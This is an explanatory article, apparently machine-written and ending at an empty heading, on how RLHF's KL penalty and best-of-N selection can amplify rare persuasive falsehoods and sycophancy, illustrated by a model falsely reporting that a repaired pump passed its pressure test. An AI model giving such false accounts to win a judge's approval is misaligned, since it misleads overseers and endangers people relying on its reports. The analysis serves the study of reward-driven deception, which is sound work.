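# How a small KL budget can permit consequential deception

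## Why trained models are held close to a reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments of its outputs. The model writes, a judge scores the output, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers usually start from a model that already writes well and follows instructions, and they often add a penalty to the training objective for moving away from that model. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), a measure from information theory of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

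The KL penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. It also offers some hope that a model kept close to an honest reference model will stay honest. It is less clear that the penalty can ensure this, because KL divergence depends only on the probabilities the models assign to text, not on what the text leads a reader to do.

### Probabilities of tokens and outputs

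A language model builds text out of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling procedure draws one of them, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product, as *Definitions & Background*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, explains. For a prompt x and an output y of T tokens,

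$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 make an output with probability 0.04. A long output has hundreds of such factors, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that their product can be extremely small even though token probabilities are usually above zero. So nearly any text, true or false, has a nonzero probability under nearly any model, and training moves probability from some texts to others.

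The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The *reference model* is a fixed model that developers use to measure how far the policy has moved. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can be an earlier checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run.

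### How a false claim comes to earn reward

The *judge* is the person, reward model or overseeing AI whose verdict sets the *reward*, a number attached to an output. In classic RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred output higher. That network stands in for the people during training. A program can supply the verdict when it can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code that has tests. Language models now do some of the judging too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of large language models, describes replacing conventional reward models on tasks that are hard to verify. The policy network itself grades outputs against written rubrics, and the developers train its grading along with its writing.

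The KL penalty applies to each token, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the score usually comes once, at the end of the output. A false sentence in the middle of a long answer is therefore rewarded or punished only through its effect on the final score.

The final score can reflect only what the judge is able to check. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a theoretical paper on KL penalties and flawed rewards, assumes that the reward in RLHF is always somewhat misspecified because of insufficient data, human biases and other factors. Suppose a claim rests on something the judge can't see, such as a measurement or a log entry. The judge can then compare the true and false versions only by how plausible and how welcome they are, and if the false one is more welcome, it scores higher. The judge need not be careless for this to happen. If the outputs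 the judge has seen so far were mostly honest, trusting them was reasonable, and it stays reasonable until training changes how often the trusted claims are false.

Better judges help with part of the problem. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on another large language model, describes reward models that output only a score as easier to exploit through superficial patterns, and language models used as judges as more robust but more variable in their scores. Even a robust judge can't check a model's claims against the log if it doesn't have the log.

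"Deception" here means a false claim that earns reward, whatever the model intends. Many writers reserve the word for cases with an intention to mislead, but intentions are hard to establish in a neural network, and neither the reward nor the KL divergence includes a term for them. A person who relies on the claim is in the same position whether or not the model intended to mislead. The broad definition also includes mistakes that happen to earn reward, which is appropriate for a question about training because an algorithm that reinforces high-scoring outputs will reinforce these mistakes as readily as deliberate lies.

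A *persuasive falsehood* is an output that contains a false claim and that the judge scores above the honest alternative. If the judge's decision depends on a particular statement in a longer output, that statement is a *crucial claim*.

Suppose a language model writes a 1,000-token safety assessment of a repaired pump, and a judge reads it to decide whether to approve the repair. The assessment covers the damage, the repair method, the materials and the result of a pressure test, which the pump failed. The judge cannot see the test record and relies largely on the assessment's account of it. The reference model reports the result correctly in 999 of 1,000 outputs. The other output states that the pump passed, so the judge approves the repair and gives that output a higher score.

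The sentence about the test is the crucial claim, and the output with the false version is the persuasive falsehood. The reference model produces the persuasive falsehood with probability p = 0.001, called the *reference probability*, so by most ordinary standards it is honest about the test. The *reward gap* Δ is the reward of the persuasive falsehood minus the reward of the honest alternative. The rest of the two assessments can be identical, word for word.

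### What the KL divergence measures

Write π for the policy and π_ref for the reference. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference, for a given prompt, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give each possible output. It is the average logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference's, with each output weighted by how often the policy produces it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, and one nat corresponds to a probability ratio of about 2.72.

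Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies. The reference model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, while the policy gives each reply half the time. "Yes" has become less common, with a log ratio of ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.588, and "no" has become five times as common, with a log ratio of ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.609. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the policy's replies, 0.5 × (−0.588) + 0.5 × 1.609, or about 0.51 nats. This average is never negative, even though single terms can be, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical.

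The order of the two distributions matters. Weighting by the reference's replies instead of the policy's gives 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609, about 0.37 nats. RLHF uses the first order, policy relative to reference, called the reverse KL. Lambert explains that this penalty is large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference put little. The penalty for the opposite change is small. A policy that always says "yes" has moved only ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, from this reference, while one that always says "no" has moved ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

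A language model has too many possible outputs to sum over, so developers usually estimate the KL from samples. As *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes, they sample outputs from the policy, compute each token's log probability under both the policy and the reference model, and add up the differences along each output. The average of these sums over many outputs estimates the *total KL*. Some recipes, such as the one in *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a paper on a model for catalytic materials, divide by the number of tokens. The resulting *per-token KL* is much smaller for the same change in the policy.

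### The case for staying close

According to Kwa and colleagues, the penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping the policy near the kind of text that model was trained on. The reward model's scores are meaningful for such text but may mean very little for text far from it, and a policy trained to maximize them there can end up producing a narrow set of responses that exploit the errors.

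Lambert lists failures seen in practice: nonsense, repeated text, sudden changes of language, too many special characters, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in an extremely wrong answer. Shah and colleagues add that developers also use the KL penalty to limit forgetting, the loss of skills the model had before. Kwa and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Gao and others in which models were trained on a flawed reward, and their performance by the true standard began to fall once the KL divergence grew too large.

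A reader would notice most of these failures. The hope is that staying close to the reference also limits dishonesty that a reader would miss. If the reference rarely makes a certain false claim, and the policy's probabilities stay near the reference's, then the policy should rarely make it either, and the judge's trust in such claims should stay about as well founded as before. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to know in advance which false claims would be rewarded.

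A small enough KL divergence from the reference model provably limits how much more likely deception can become. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that the probability of any event under the policy differs from its probability under the reference by at most the square root of half the KL divergence. At a total of 0.02 nats, no event can become more than 10 percentage points more likely, including the event that the assessment misreports the test. The bound loosens quickly, reaching 100 percentage points at 2 nats, where it excludes nothing. A policy at 2 nats may still be honest, but ruling out lies requires another argument.

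Kwa and colleagues looked for such an argument and found that it depends on the errors in the reward. If the errors are independent of true quality and light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are vanishingly rare, then weakening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true quality, provided that quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward at almost no KL divergence while being no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models that looked mostly light-tailed, but they doubted that the errors were independent of quality and concluded that the KL term alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. In the pump case the errors are not independent, because the judge's error occurs on exactly those outputs that misreport the test.

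### Penalties, budgets and current recipes

Developers can hold a policy near its reference in two ways. A *penalty* subtracts the divergence from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The *KL coefficient* β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to it. The best policy under this objective is the reference reweighted by reward. A *KL budget* is an upper limit on the divergence, either in total per output or on average per token, with no penalty for divergence within the limit.

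A KL penalty and a KL budget behave differently when a falsehood earns a high reward. Under a penalty, multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as cutting β to a tenth, so the policy moves further from the reference model, whereas a budget keeps the same limit. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10*, a set of slides for a course on RLHF, that the first RLHF work on language models combined the two ideas. It set a target KL divergence and used a controller to raise or lower β by at most 2% per update to reach it. Later work has mostly used a small fixed β or no KL term.

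A KL term does not always have the effect its formula specifies, because the effect depends on how developers implement it. Shah and colleagues compared common implementations. When developers add the simplest estimate of the divergence to the reward, the updates follow the intended objective on average. The same estimate has zero average effect on the updates if developers put it directly into the loss function. In tests on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, putting it in the loss made training unstable at several settings of β.

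Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 penalize KL divergence from a reference model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the strength of this penalty by domain and reports that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. The DeepSeek-V4 report describes settings "closely aligned" with that earlier work, which suggests that the penalty remains, though the report does not explicitly state this. *CatalyticMLLM* also keeps the penalty, partly to prevent what it calls "exploitative outputs".

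Other recipes have dropped the KL penalty. The GLM-5 developers removed it from reasoning training to speed up improvement. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, omits it because two GPUs could not hold both the policy and a reference model. Lambert reports that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. He also reports that on TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small KL term made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set its coefficient β to zero.

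Lambert's explanation is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models are. If a program checks the answer, a false answer seldom earns a reward, so the KL penalty matters less. The penalty matters most when the verdict is an opinion, as with the judge reading about the pump. The division is not clean, since the GLM-5 developers dropped the penalty in a stage where some of the verdicts come from judge models.

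A policy can stay close to its starting model even without a KL penalty. Lambert cites research in which reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tended towards solutions close to the starting model in KL divergence, although nothing in the objective required it. A small divergence leaves the same room for a false test result whether or not a penalty kept it small.

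## The best policy under a KL penalty is the reference reweighted by reward

A KL penalty trades reward against distance from the reference model, and the policy that makes the best trade has an exact formula. For any prompt, reward and KL coefficient β, the formula gives the probability of every output, including a persuasive falsehood. It assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over outputs and that training reaches the objective's maximum. Real training meets these assumptions only roughly, but the formula still shows which policies the objective favours.

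### Deriving the optimum

Fix one prompt, so that the policy is a single distribution π(y). Written out as sums, the penalized objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Both sums weight their terms by π(y), so they combine into one. Take −β outside and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β):

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

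The sum now looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the quantities in the denominator. Those quantities need not add up to one, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total, the normalizer Z, makes them one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Now replace the denominator by Zπ*(y) and split the logarithm:

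$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z.$$

The term β log Z is the same for every policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π*. We get this distribution, called the *tilted optimum*, by multiplying each output's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescaling the results to sum to one.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the optimum this way. The last equation also shows that any other policy falls short of the best objective value by β times its KL divergence from the tilted optimum, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes.

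### A worked example

Suppose the reference model always writes one of three assessments of the repaired pump. In 80% of outputs it plainly reports the failed pressure test, and the judge gives this a reward of 0. In 19.9% it reports the failure and adds a plan for fixing the pump, which earns 0.5. In the remaining 0.1% it states that the pump passed, which earns 1.

With β = 0.2, the three factors exp(r/β) are 1, 12.2 and 148.4. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.8, 2.42 and 0.148, which sum to Z = 3.37. Dividing by Z gives new probabilities of 23.7%, 71.9% and 4.4%. The same steps with other values of β give the rest of the table.

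| | Plain report of failure | Failure with repair plan | False pass | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| β = 1 | 70.7% | 29.0% | 0.24% | 0.02 |
| β = 0.2 | 23.7% | 71.9% | 4.4% | 0.80 |
| β = 0.1 | 1.5% | 56.4% | 42.1% | 3.07 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.0002% | 0.9% | 99.1% | 6.81 |

As β begins to fall, the reweighting mostly favours the honest report with a plan, which is an improvement and what the developers wanted. The false pass has a larger factor, but its starting probability is so low that it remains unlikely. As β falls further, the gap between the factors widens until the false pass becomes more likely than either honest report.

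### The same policies under a KL budget

Developers who set a KL budget instead of a penalty get a policy from the same family. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that the policy with the highest expected reward within a given budget is unique and is the reference reweighted by exponentiated reward, with β determined by the budget. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) includes a similar proof.

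When β is set so that the tilted optimum uses exactly the whole KL budget, that optimum is also the best policy within the budget. Any policy that earned more reward within the budget would have a KL divergence no larger, so it would also do better under the penalty. But the tilted optimum is already the best policy under the penalty. In the example, a budget of 0.80 nats therefore corresponds to the row for β = 0.2. The correspondence ends at ln 1000, or 6.91 nats, because a policy that always writes the false pass fits within any larger budget.

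Other training methods can't do much better on honesty if they also nearly match the maximum reward. Yang and colleagues show that a policy within the budget whose expected reward is within ε of the maximum has a KL divergence of at most ε/β from the tilted optimum. At the budget of 3.07 nats, β is 0.1, so a policy whose expected reward is 0.01 below the maximum lies within 0.1 nats of the optimum. By Pinsker's inequality, its rate of false passes differs from the optimum's 42% by at most 22 percentage points, so it misreports the test at least about 20% of the time.

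### The odds between two outputs

The normalizer Z depends on every output the model could write, which makes it impractical to compute for a language model. It cancels when one output's probability is divided by another's:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

The new odds between two outputs are the reference odds times the exponential of their reward difference divided by β, so they don't depend on any other output. In the example, the reference produces the plain report 800 times as often as the false pass. At β = 0.1, the reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the false pass by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so the false pass becomes about 28 times as common as the plain report.

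Two outputs are equally likely when the reward difference equals β times the difference in their log reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a small artificial problem with two good answers, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. Under the formula, the tie is at β = 0.132, and in their runs the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. For the false pass and the report with a plan, the tie is at β = 0.094, just below the 0.1 in the table.

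Because the reward difference is in an exponent, a small difference can outweigh the reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Even a response with a reference probability of one in a trillion becomes far more likely than a common response whose reward is 0.1 lower.

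### Equal rewards keep the reference odds

If two outputs have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and their relative odds are the same as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this holds for every value of β, so weakening the penalty does not make the rarer output more likely relative to the other.

The reweighting gives some protection when the judge only accepts or rejects. Suppose that for some prompt the judge accepts 30% of the reference model's outputs, and 1% of those are false. Every accepted output earns 1 and every rejected one earns 0, so the reweighting multiplies the weight of every accepted output by the same factor, exp(1/β). The false share of accepted outputs therefore stays at 1%. Accepted falsehoods rise from 0.3% of all outputs towards 1%, but only because the judge accepts nearly everything the policy writes.

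The protection applies to each prompt separately, and a judge usually sees many prompts. Suppose half of all pumps pass their test and half fail, and the judge accepts every assessment that reports a pass. The reference model reports every real pass correctly and misreports one failure in a thousand as a pass, so about 0.1% of accepted assessments are false. With β = 0.1, the tilted optimum misreports 96% of the failures, and 49% of accepted assessments are false. For a failed pump, every accepted assessment was already false under the reference model, so the false share for that prompt could not rise. The overall share rose because training made these false assessments far more common, while the pumps that passed were already always reported as passing.

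### Concentration on one kind of output

Without a KL term, the best policy always writes the top-scoring output. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse and note that it happens even if the reward is perfect. They say the KL penalty prevents it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a formal guarantee that if the reference gives every output a nonzero probability, the optimal policy does too, so it can't collapse to a single output.

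The guarantee is true but weak, since nonzero probabilities can be tiny. At β = 0.05, the plain report of the failed test still has a positive probability, but it is less than two in a million. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings favour a concentrated policy even with perfect training. Their published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), reports that the optimum tends to concentrate on one group of similar, high-reward outputs when the penalty is weak or all correct answers earn equal rewards. The highest-reward outputs dominate under a weak penalty, and equal rewards leave the reference's preferences among correct answers unchanged.

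They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer with either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one run ended up always giving the same answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The odds formula explains a lasting preference for 1 but not the runs that settled on 2, so some of the collapse must come from the training process rather than the objective.

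Their remedy adjusts the reward so that every output above a chosen threshold becomes equally likely at the optimum, however rare it was in the reference model. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The drawback for honesty is that a rare false output that clears the threshold would become as likely as a common true one. Without the change, equal rewards would keep the true output more likely, as it was in the reference model.

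### Outputs the reference never produces

An output with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the best policy, because zero times any reward factor is still zero. A policy that could produce such an output would have infinite KL divergence from the reference, and so an infinite penalty. Lambert describes the tilt as moving probability towards high-reward outputs while staying inside the reference's support, the set of outputs the reference can produce.

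This hardly restricts a language model, since nearly every text has a nonzero probability. In practice, though, many texts are too improbable to turn up in a finite number of samples, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. An output with probability p appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to zero when p is far below 1/n.

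Wu and colleagues looked at how far training moves this practical boundary. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, sampling hundreds to thousands of attempts per question. After training, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 questions that its starting model never had, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Training helped mostly by making correct answers that the starting model could already produce more frequent. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, it raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, yet with 2,048 attempts the models before and after training could both solve every puzzle. The developers periodically reset the reference model during this training, so the formula for a fixed reference does not apply exactly, but the pattern is what reweighting would produce.

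Those experiments rewarded correctness. Reweighting works the same way when the reward is a judge's approval, and a falsehood that appears in one in a thousand of the reference's outputs is common enough to turn up in ordinary sampling.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted optimum as an application of Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence, and the tilted optimum is the posterior. Training with a KL penalty then amounts to variational inference, which searches a restricted family of distributions, in this case those the neural network can represent, for the one closest to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) connects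 the same equivalence to control as inference, an older line of work that treats choosing actions as statistical inference.

In the simplest case, the reward acts as a filter. If a chatbot must never use curse words, the posterior gives zero probability to every output that contains one and keeps the rest in their original proportions. With graded rewards the update is softer, and β sets its strength. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong KL penalty as giving a modest update and a very weak one as treating the evidence as close to absolute truth. Halving β squares every factor exp(r/β), which is equivalent to applying the same Bayesian update twice.

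Korbak and colleagues value this reading mainly because it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Either can fail without the other, so training may closely approximate a bad target.

In the Bayesian reading, the reward is evidence only of what the judge likes, whereas evidence in ordinary inference bears on what is true. For the failed pump, the posterior gives the probability that the model wrote each assessment, given that the judge was pleased with it. A false pass is plausible on that evidence, so a flawless Bayesian update makes the policy less honest. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their limitations section. They take the reward model as given, but note that it is always a proxy that training can exploit, and that paid raters in two studies agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

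They also note that the theory doesn't explain why reward in one set of experiments rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little help in choosing β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence. It also reports a finding that the penalty yielded more proxy reward at a given divergence but no more true reward.

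### Choosing the best of N samples

Reweighting doesn't require training. In *best-of-N* selection, a developer draws N outputs from the reference model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. This leaves the reference model unchanged, but the selected outputs follow a new distribution.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give that distribution for the case where no two outputs have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that one reference output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N samples score no higher than y with probability F(y)ᴺ, and all of them score lower with probability F⁻(y)ᴺ. The best sample is y itself in the difference between these cases:

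$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

For the top-scoring output, F is 1 and F⁻ is 1 − p, where p is its probability under the reference model. Best-of-N therefore returns it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the chance that it appears at least once in N samples. If the false pass always scores highest and has p = 0.001, then with N = 1,000 the judge receives it with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though the reference model reports the test correctly 99.9% of the time.

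The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference is at most

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 5.91 nats for N = 1,000. Many papers had used this expression as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and a loose one when a few outputs carry most of the probability. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as N increases. For the pump, suppose the assessments differ only in whether they report a pass or a failure. The divergence at N = 1,000 is then 3.71 nats.

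In that two-output case, best-of-1,000 gives the same distribution as the tilted optimum for β = Δ/7.45, where Δ is the reward gap. But best-of-N uses only the ranking of the outputs, so if the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.01, it still returns the false pass 63% of the time. Under a KL penalty with β set for the larger gap, the optimal policy would return it only about 0.11% of the time, close to the reference rate. Selection can therefore be much more dangerous than penalized training when the judge scores the falsehood only slightly higher.

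Under certain assumptions, best-of-N and exponential tilting become similar for long outputs. Yang and colleagues prove this for a model that draws each token independently and a reward that adds up scores for single tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to models with memory. In experiments, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-N with exponential tilting, approximated by reweighting 8,192 reference outputs per prompt, and found that true reward followed the same scaling law.

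These theorems are less informative about a single false sentence. They assume that the reward is a sum of token scores, which excludes a verdict that depends on one claim. The result for models with memory also concerns the KL divergence between the two methods divided by the output length. That ratio can shrink to zero while the methods still differ by several nats on whether the pump passed.

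## When the reweighting amplifies rare persuasive falsehoods

The tilted optimal policy can produce a falsehood most of the time even if the reference model produces it only once in a thousand attempts. Whether this happens depends on how rare the falsehood is under the reference, how much more reward it earns than the truth, and the KL coefficient β.

### From one in a thousand to nearly always

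With simplified rewards for the assessment of the repaired pump, every honest version earns 0 and every false pass earns 1, so the reward gap is Δ = 1. The reference model produces a false pass with probability p = 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999. The tilted optimum multiplies these odds by exp(Δ/β).

| β | Factor exp(Δ/β) | Share of false passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
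| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.73% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.145 | 989 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.9998% |

The earlier example with three kinds of assessment had only 42% false passes at β = 0.1. In that example, an honest report with a repair plan earned half as much reward as the false pass and kept a large share of the probability, whereas no honest version earns any reward here.

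By the odds formula, the false pass and the truth are equally likely at

$$\beta = \frac{\Delta}{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)}.$$

For the pump this is 1/ln 999, or about 0.145. The rate of false passes changes abruptly around that value because each increase of 1 in 1/β multiplies the odds of a false pass by 2.72. When the odds are very low, the falsehood stays rare after such an increase, but near break-even its probability rises by more than 20 percentage points. The rate climbs from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.21 to 0.11. Tests at a higher β would give developers little warning, because even at β = 0.5 a sample of 100 assessments has roughly an even chance of containing no false pass.

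A rarer falsehood is only slightly safer, because the break-even β depends on p only through a logarithm. If the reference model misreported the test once in a billion outputs instead of once in a thousand, the break-even β would fall by two thirds, to 0.048. The reward gap matters more, because the break-even β is proportional to it. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward gap of 0.007 makes a falsehood that the reference model produces once in a thousand outputs as likely as the truth.

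### The general condition

Real outputs of the same kind can receive different rewards. For example, the judge may score a blunt false pass very differently from one full of invented detail. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a condition that covers such cases. The paper studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm a user's belief even when the belief is wrong, but its theorem applies to any behaviour measured by a bounded number g(y). For a yes-or-no behaviour, g(y) is 1 if the output y shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

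The average of g under the tilted optimum is the reference model's average of g × exp(r/β), divided by the normalizer Z. And Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the reference model's average of g therefore leaves a covariance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}.$$

Since Z is always positive, a behaviour becomes more common on a given prompt exactly when it has a positive covariance with the reward factor exp(r/β) under the reference model. This means that outputs with more of the behaviour tend to have larger reward factors. Over a set of prompts, the behaviour can rise on average while falling on many individual prompts.

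For a yes-or-no behaviour with reference probability p, let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among outputs that show the behaviour and m₀ the average among the rest. The change in the behaviour's probability is then

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

and the behaviour rises exactly when m₁ exceeds m₀. From the factor p(1 − p), Shapira and colleagues infer that amplification effectively disappears when the reference model is confident, because p is then close to 0 or 1. This is right only if the reward factors are moderate. For the pump, p(1 − p) is about 0.001, but at β = 0.1 the false passes have a reward factor 22,026 times that of the honest reports, and they take over anyway.

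When β is large, optimization pressure is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The change is then approximately Cov(g, r)/β, so a yes-or-no behaviour becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the alternatives. This test is much easier to apply because it needs only two averages, but the approximation can be badly wrong about the size of the change. At β = 0.1, the approximation gives a 1-percentage-point increase in false passes, while the exact increase is 96 points.

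The approximation is more accurate if we apply it in small steps and recompute the covariance under the current policy each time. In the pump case, where q is the rate of false passes, each small increase in 1/β raises q in proportion to q(1 − q)Δ. So q grows slowly while it is small and fastest at q = 1/2, which explains the abrupt change in the table.

### A few high scores can reverse the direction

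Comparing the average rewards of true and false outputs can also be misleading about whether reweighting makes falsehoods more common. The reweighting is exponential in reward, so it favors the highest-scoring outputs, and more strongly as β falls. A few very high-scoring false outputs can therefore outweigh many low-scoring false ones.

Suppose the judge gives an honest report a reward of 1 and a bare false claim that the pump passed a reward of 0. Under the reference policy, one false pass in a hundred includes an invented table of pressure readings, and the judge gives this version 3. False passes therefore earn only 0.03 on average, and weak pressure makes the policy more honest. The rate of false passes falls from 0.1% under the reference policy to 0.044% at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it is 0.068%, still below the reference rate. It exceeds the reference rate once β falls below about 0.445, and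 at β = 0.2 the policy writes a false pass 18% of the time, nearly always with the invented readings.

Shapira and colleagues prove that weak and strong optimization pressure can have opposite effects, using an example in which the rare high rewards go to honesty. Agreement always earns 1, while corrections usually earn 0 but occasionally earn much more than 1. Weak pressure then increases sycophancy, and strong pressure reduces it. Rare high scores from a reward model can therefore favour honesty as easily as dishonesty, and measurements at one strength may not predict the effect at another.

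Best-of-N selection behaves similarly. Shapira and colleagues show that, if no two outputs tie, the change in a behaviour is N times its covariance with Uᴺ⁻¹, where U is the share of reference outputs that score no higher than the given one. As N grows, nearly all the weight goes to the top-scoring outputs. In the example with invented readings, the judge receives a false pass about 0.01% of the time at N = 10 and about 1% at N = 1,000, compared with the reference rate of 0.1%.

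### How raters' preferences become a reward gap

In RLHF, the reward gap that reweighting amplifies usually comes from the comparisons that developers use to fit the reward model. The standard Bradley–Terry model treats the log odds that one output beats another as the difference between their rewards, so if raters choose the false pass over the honest report 60% of the time, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this mild preference yields a policy that misreports the test 77% of the time.

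For sycophancy, the relevant comparisons are between a response that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, then average these over all pairs. If the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry form and the data are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward for agreement minus the mean reward for correction.

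Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower mean reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log odds are about −0.09 because of the responses that almost always lose. Real preferences may also not fit the Bradley–Terry form. In that case, Shapira and colleagues can guarantee that the fitted rewards favour agreement only if the bias exceeds a margin that grows with the reward model's fitting error. They construct a case with four responses in which the average log odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07.

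Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes cause much of the bias, it should be worst when the person who writes the prompt also rates the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

### Measuring the gap in real reward models

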